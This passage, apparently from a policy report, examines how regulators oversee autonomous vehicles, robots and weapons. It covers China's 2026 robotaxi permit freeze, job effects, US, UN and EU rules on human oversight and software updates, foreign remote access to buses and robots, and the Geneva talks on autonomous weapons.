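Much depends on how the DMV applies its standard of "unreasonable risk", which, as Covington points out, the rules do not define. This discretion lets the department respond to errors nobody foresaw, but it also lets a more lenient director do nothing.

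### China's freeze on new permits

In April 2026, Chinese regulators responded to the Wuhan outage by suspending new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed people quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The suspension barred companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new test projects or expanding into new cities. Three government agencies also told cities with driverless services to review them. The Standard reported that Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's account.

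Baidu's cars in Wuhan were taken off the road, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running. The freeze therefore inconvenienced few passengers, but it also left on the road any car with the same weakness as Baidu's. If the cause was a rule that made cars stop where they were when they lost their connection, other companies may well have had a similar rule.

Bloomberg reported on 23 July that some cities were gradually resuming permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June. One of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to the report, which The Straits Times carried as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By 3 August, passengers could again order a Baidu taxi in three districts of Wuhan, according to 凤凰网科技.

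Neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the outage by the time permits resumed. Regulators may have privately learned the cause and checked the fix. But outsiders cannot tell whether the review made another outage less likely or whether officials decided that the industry had waited long enough. The Straits Times mentions another motive, China's competition with the United States to lead the industry.

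Regulators also held back approvals for several months in late 2024, but that earlier freeze was meant to calm residents of Wuhan, who had protested that Baidu's taxis would put drivers out of work.

These tools differ in what they stop and what they leave running:

| Tool | Example | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency closure of an area | California, since July 2026 | Driverless cars entering the area | Service everywhere else |
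| Operating restriction | Waymo, November 2026 | Driving on the state's freeways | Service on city streets |
| Suspension of a permit | Cruise, October 2023 | One company's driverless cars in the state | Its competitors |
| Freeze on new permits | China, April to July 2026 | Growth at every company | Most existing services |
| Federal recall | Waymo's school-bus software | The defect, if the correction works | Usually the whole service |

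Freezing fleet growth is a poor response to a dangerous error in cars already on the road, because those cars keep driving. A freeze makes more sense when regulators suspect that a whole industry has grown faster than its safeguards. For a known error, restricting driving in the conditions where it occurs protects people sooner and burdens passengers less.

### What an interruption costs

In September 2026 Waymo gave about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California. If the state suspended the company, most of those passengers could call a human driver instead. Some would be worse off than others, including blind passengers, who have often complained that human drivers refuse their guide dogs. If Waymo's crash record holds up, moving its passengers into other cars would also cause some ordinary crashes that its own cars would have avoided.

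Suspending driverless taxis causes more disruption as human drivers leave the business. Suppose driverless taxis provide 10 per cent of a city's rides and a regulator suspends them. Human drivers then have to carry 11 per cent more passengers than usual, which they could probably manage by working longer. If driverless taxis provide 60 per cent, the remaining drivers would have to carry two and a half times as many passengers as usual, and most of the stranded passengers would not get a ride. The regulator may then put up with a fault it would have punished a few years before, even though the law is the same.

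Having several operators with different software would help, because a regulator could suspend one while the others kept running. A city or state might cap any one company's share of the market, or require that a second operator be able to expand quickly. Either policy could also shift more trips to a company with a worse safety record. A freeze on all new permits protects the company with the most cars from competition.

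### Drivers' jobs

With about 4,500 cars, Waymo is too small to show up in national employment figures, so the debate over jobs relies on projections and comparisons. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each carrying passengers 16 hours a day, would do the work of about 56,000 full-time drivers. At Waymo's ratio of 43 cars to each remote assistant on duty, the company would need about 2,000 assistants to cover every hour of the week. It would also employ cleaners and technicians, and some passengers would take trips they would not otherwise have taken. Driving jobs would still probably fall by far more than these other jobs grew.

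Uber's arrival is the closest measured precedent for robotaxis. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey found in 2018 that it cut the hourly earnings of conventional taxi drivers on a payroll in American cities by about 10 per cent, but did not reduce the number of conventional taxi drivers. If robotaxis have a similar effect, pay will fall before jobs do. The comparison is limited because Uber's cars also needed drivers.

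Estimates of how much truck driving could be automated depend on what the technology can do. Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav calculated in 2022 that automation could take over up to 94 per cent of the hours Americans spend driving long-haul trucks if it worked in all weather, but only about 10 per cent if it were confined to the sunny southern states. A 2021 study for the US Department of Transportation found that cheaper freight would slightly raise total employment, and that enough drivers would retire or change jobs anyway to cover the lost driving jobs, unless companies adopted the trucks quickly. A rise in total employment would still do little for an older driver who lost their job.

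The dispute escalated when California's new rules allowed driverless trucks of more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the DMV in August, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026). *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies approved for tests. Before deployment, a truck maker has to complete a million test miles, at least 200,000 of them in California.

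Safety rules are a clumsy way to protect jobs. If a regulator holds back safe machines to save drivers' jobs, people may stop believing it when it says a machine is dangerous. Retraining, early pensions or a levy on driverless rides would address the loss of income directly, though unions have good reason to doubt that these will arrive in time.

### National and international rules

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve a driving system before it goes on sale, and mostly acts after a defect appears. For nearly a decade it has encouraged companies to publish assessments of their own safety, but according to Covington it does not approve or comment on them. California now requires a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough, which DMV staff evaluate. A lawyer for the industry told FreightWaves that at least 26 states have lighter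 rules.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill that a U.S. House subcommittee approved in February, would require a safety case nationwide. It would also bar states from setting their own performance standards for driverless vehicles. Each maker could sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year that do not meet federal standards written for cars with human drivers, up from 2,500.

Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule, because the same software release runs in every state and fifty separate approvals would be unworkable. But it was a state that took Waymo off the freeways in November. A federal law that removes states' power to restrict fleets would leave people less protected unless it lets NHTSA restrict a fleet within days.

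The regulation of remote assistance has the same gap. California's rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff, but no national standard limits how many vehicles one assistant may serve. Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the practice and said he is preparing legislation.

Countries that apply a 1958 UN agreement, including Japan and most of Europe, approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the responsible forum for a vote in June. The draft would require a safety case, audits of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and reports on the vehicle's performance in service. Under the draft, the system should drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

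An older UN rule, Regulation No. 156, already requires a carmaker to check whether new software affects anything the authorities approved and, if it does, to return to them before releasing it. The EU has required this for all new cars since July 2024. The rule comes closer than California's list to giving the public a say over updates, though the carmaker is the first to judge what its own update affects.

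Neither the United States nor China belongs to the 1958 agreement, so the countries with the largest robotaxi fleets will not have to follow these regulations at home. The Straits Times reports that China is drafting its own rules for high-level autonomous driving.

### Human oversight in European law

The European Union has gone furthest in writing human control of machines into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that protect people's safety. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this must be able to:

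- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

This sensible list reflects many of the problems that Bainbridge and later psychologists found. But overriding one robot is much easier than overriding hundreds in the same minute. Article 14 requires oversight proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, and leaves the maker and the user to work out how many people that takes.

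Article 14 also does not apply directly to driverless taxis, because cars have their own approval system. Under the Act, the Commission must instead take the article into account when it writes vehicle rules.

An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus, moved machines towards a similar arrangement. As the Council of the EU described the deal in May, the Act will no longer apply directly to products under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission will instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Manufacturers had reasonably complained that they would have to prove the same thing twice under two laws. The Commission has not yet written the new requirements, which will largely determine how much human oversight a warehouse robot must allow. The Omnibus also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those in listed uses, such as hiring and policing,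 and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, and some of its requirements are more concrete than those in Article 14. A machine that learns or acts autonomously must not go beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct it at any time. It must keep records of its safety-related decisions for one year and a log of safety software versions for five years.

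An autonomous mobile machine, such as a robot forklift, needs a supervisory function that alerts a human supervisor to danger and lets her stop the machine remotely or send it to a safe position. She must be able to see the working area, directly or through cameras, before she uses these commands. The machine must not operate when the function is off.

The regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise. A company could connect 500 forklifts to one person's screen and argue that each has a working supervisory function. To disprove this, a labour inspector would need evidence about workload of the kind that the robotaxi companies declined to give Markey.

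The regulation also has a gap for updates. A change to a machine's software requires a new safety assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which covers only changes the maker did not foresee or plan. A maker could describe its nightly updates as planned from the start. It would still be responsible for the safety of each update, and the new liability rules give it reason to be careful, but nobody outside the company has to review an update before it reaches robots in people's homes.

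### Control from abroad

A government can restrict a fleet much more easily when the people who run it are in its jurisdiction. About half of Waymo's remote assistants were in the Philippines when Markey's inquiry began, and American politicians objected on safety and security grounds. But the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin worked in Michigan. Employing assistants abroad still makes investigations harder, because an American investigator cannot easily compel a witness in Manila to testify.

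Foreign manufacturers may have more power over a fleet than foreign assistants do. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, drove a bus made by the Chinese company Yutong into a disused mine to test it away from outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could update the bus's software over the mobile network and access the controls for its battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. Nobody could steer it remotely, and Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access.

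Robots sold to the public have had similar weaknesses. Makris and Finisterre, who exposed the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots, also discovered an undocumented remote-access service in the company's Go1 robot dog. Anyone with the right key could find connected robots and take control of them. Unitree called this a security flaw and shut the service down.

Both cases demonstrate access, but not any intent by a company or the Chinese government to use it for harm. Intent matters for blame, but much less for planning, because a government that is friendly today may not be in ten years, and criminals can steal a key from an honest company. The problem is not limited to China. Any maker that can update a vehicle can probably disable it, so a British city that relies on American robotaxis depends on decisions made in California.

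A 2025 US rule bars the sale of new passenger cars with Chinese or Russian software for driving or communication from model year 2027, and with some Chinese or Russian hardware from 2030. The line between banned and permitted cars is awkward to draw, as Waymo's newest vans show. The Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds them, but Waymo says they arrive without any connection to the outside world and that it installs its own driving system in the United States.

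Ruter announced stricter security requirements for future purchases and said it would hold back incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached its buses. This gives a public body something close to a veto over any supplier's software. Inspection works only if the buyer has engineers who can judge an update, and it delays urgent fixes as well as malicious updates.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

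The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation both exclude military systems. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, so an army using them must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. But states have never agreed on rules specifically for weapons that choose their own targets.

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not settle whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference gave the group two more years to develop the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have.

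Supporters of a treaty wanted much more. Human Rights Watch (2026), together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. In October, according to Anews, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for an instrument.

The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports. The United States wanted five years instead of two, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, which carries a report by the German outlet heise online. Some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop"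 one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The United States has long maintained that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous functions can make attacks more accurate, which would spare civilians. Critics quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say the leading military powers want a free hand to develop the weapons. Both claims may be true. But accuracy is an average, and Scharre feared a weapon that is accurate on most days and then makes the same mistake in every unit.

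The Red Cross wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon, those whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. It accepts that warship crews supervise missile defences without approving each shot, since the targets are easy to identify and few civilians are nearby.

HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reproduces an interview with the news agency AFP in which Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross's weapons unit, gave examples of the risks of autonomous weapons. A weapon that circles in search of enemy radar may find one mounted on a structure that civilians also use. A soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires, and the weapon may not detect the change. After the conference, the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity.

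Germany is between the two sides. It supports banning weapons entirely beyond human control and regulating the others. It is ready to negotiate a binding protocol but has not ruled out a weaker result if everyone can accept it. A non-binding text could still influence what armies buy and how they train, but it would be easiest to ignore during a war, when it would matter most.

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without the opponents, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Opponents could not veto it, but the countries that build most of the weapons would probably stay out. Members can also leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

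Software makes any agreement harder to enforce than a ban on mines. A drone that waits for a human to approve each target may look the same as one that does not, and an army could remove the approval step from thousands of drones with an overnight update. Inspectors would need records of which software each weapon ran and who authorised it. According to the heise report, the elements the experts agreed in September do not require traceability, predictability or reliability.
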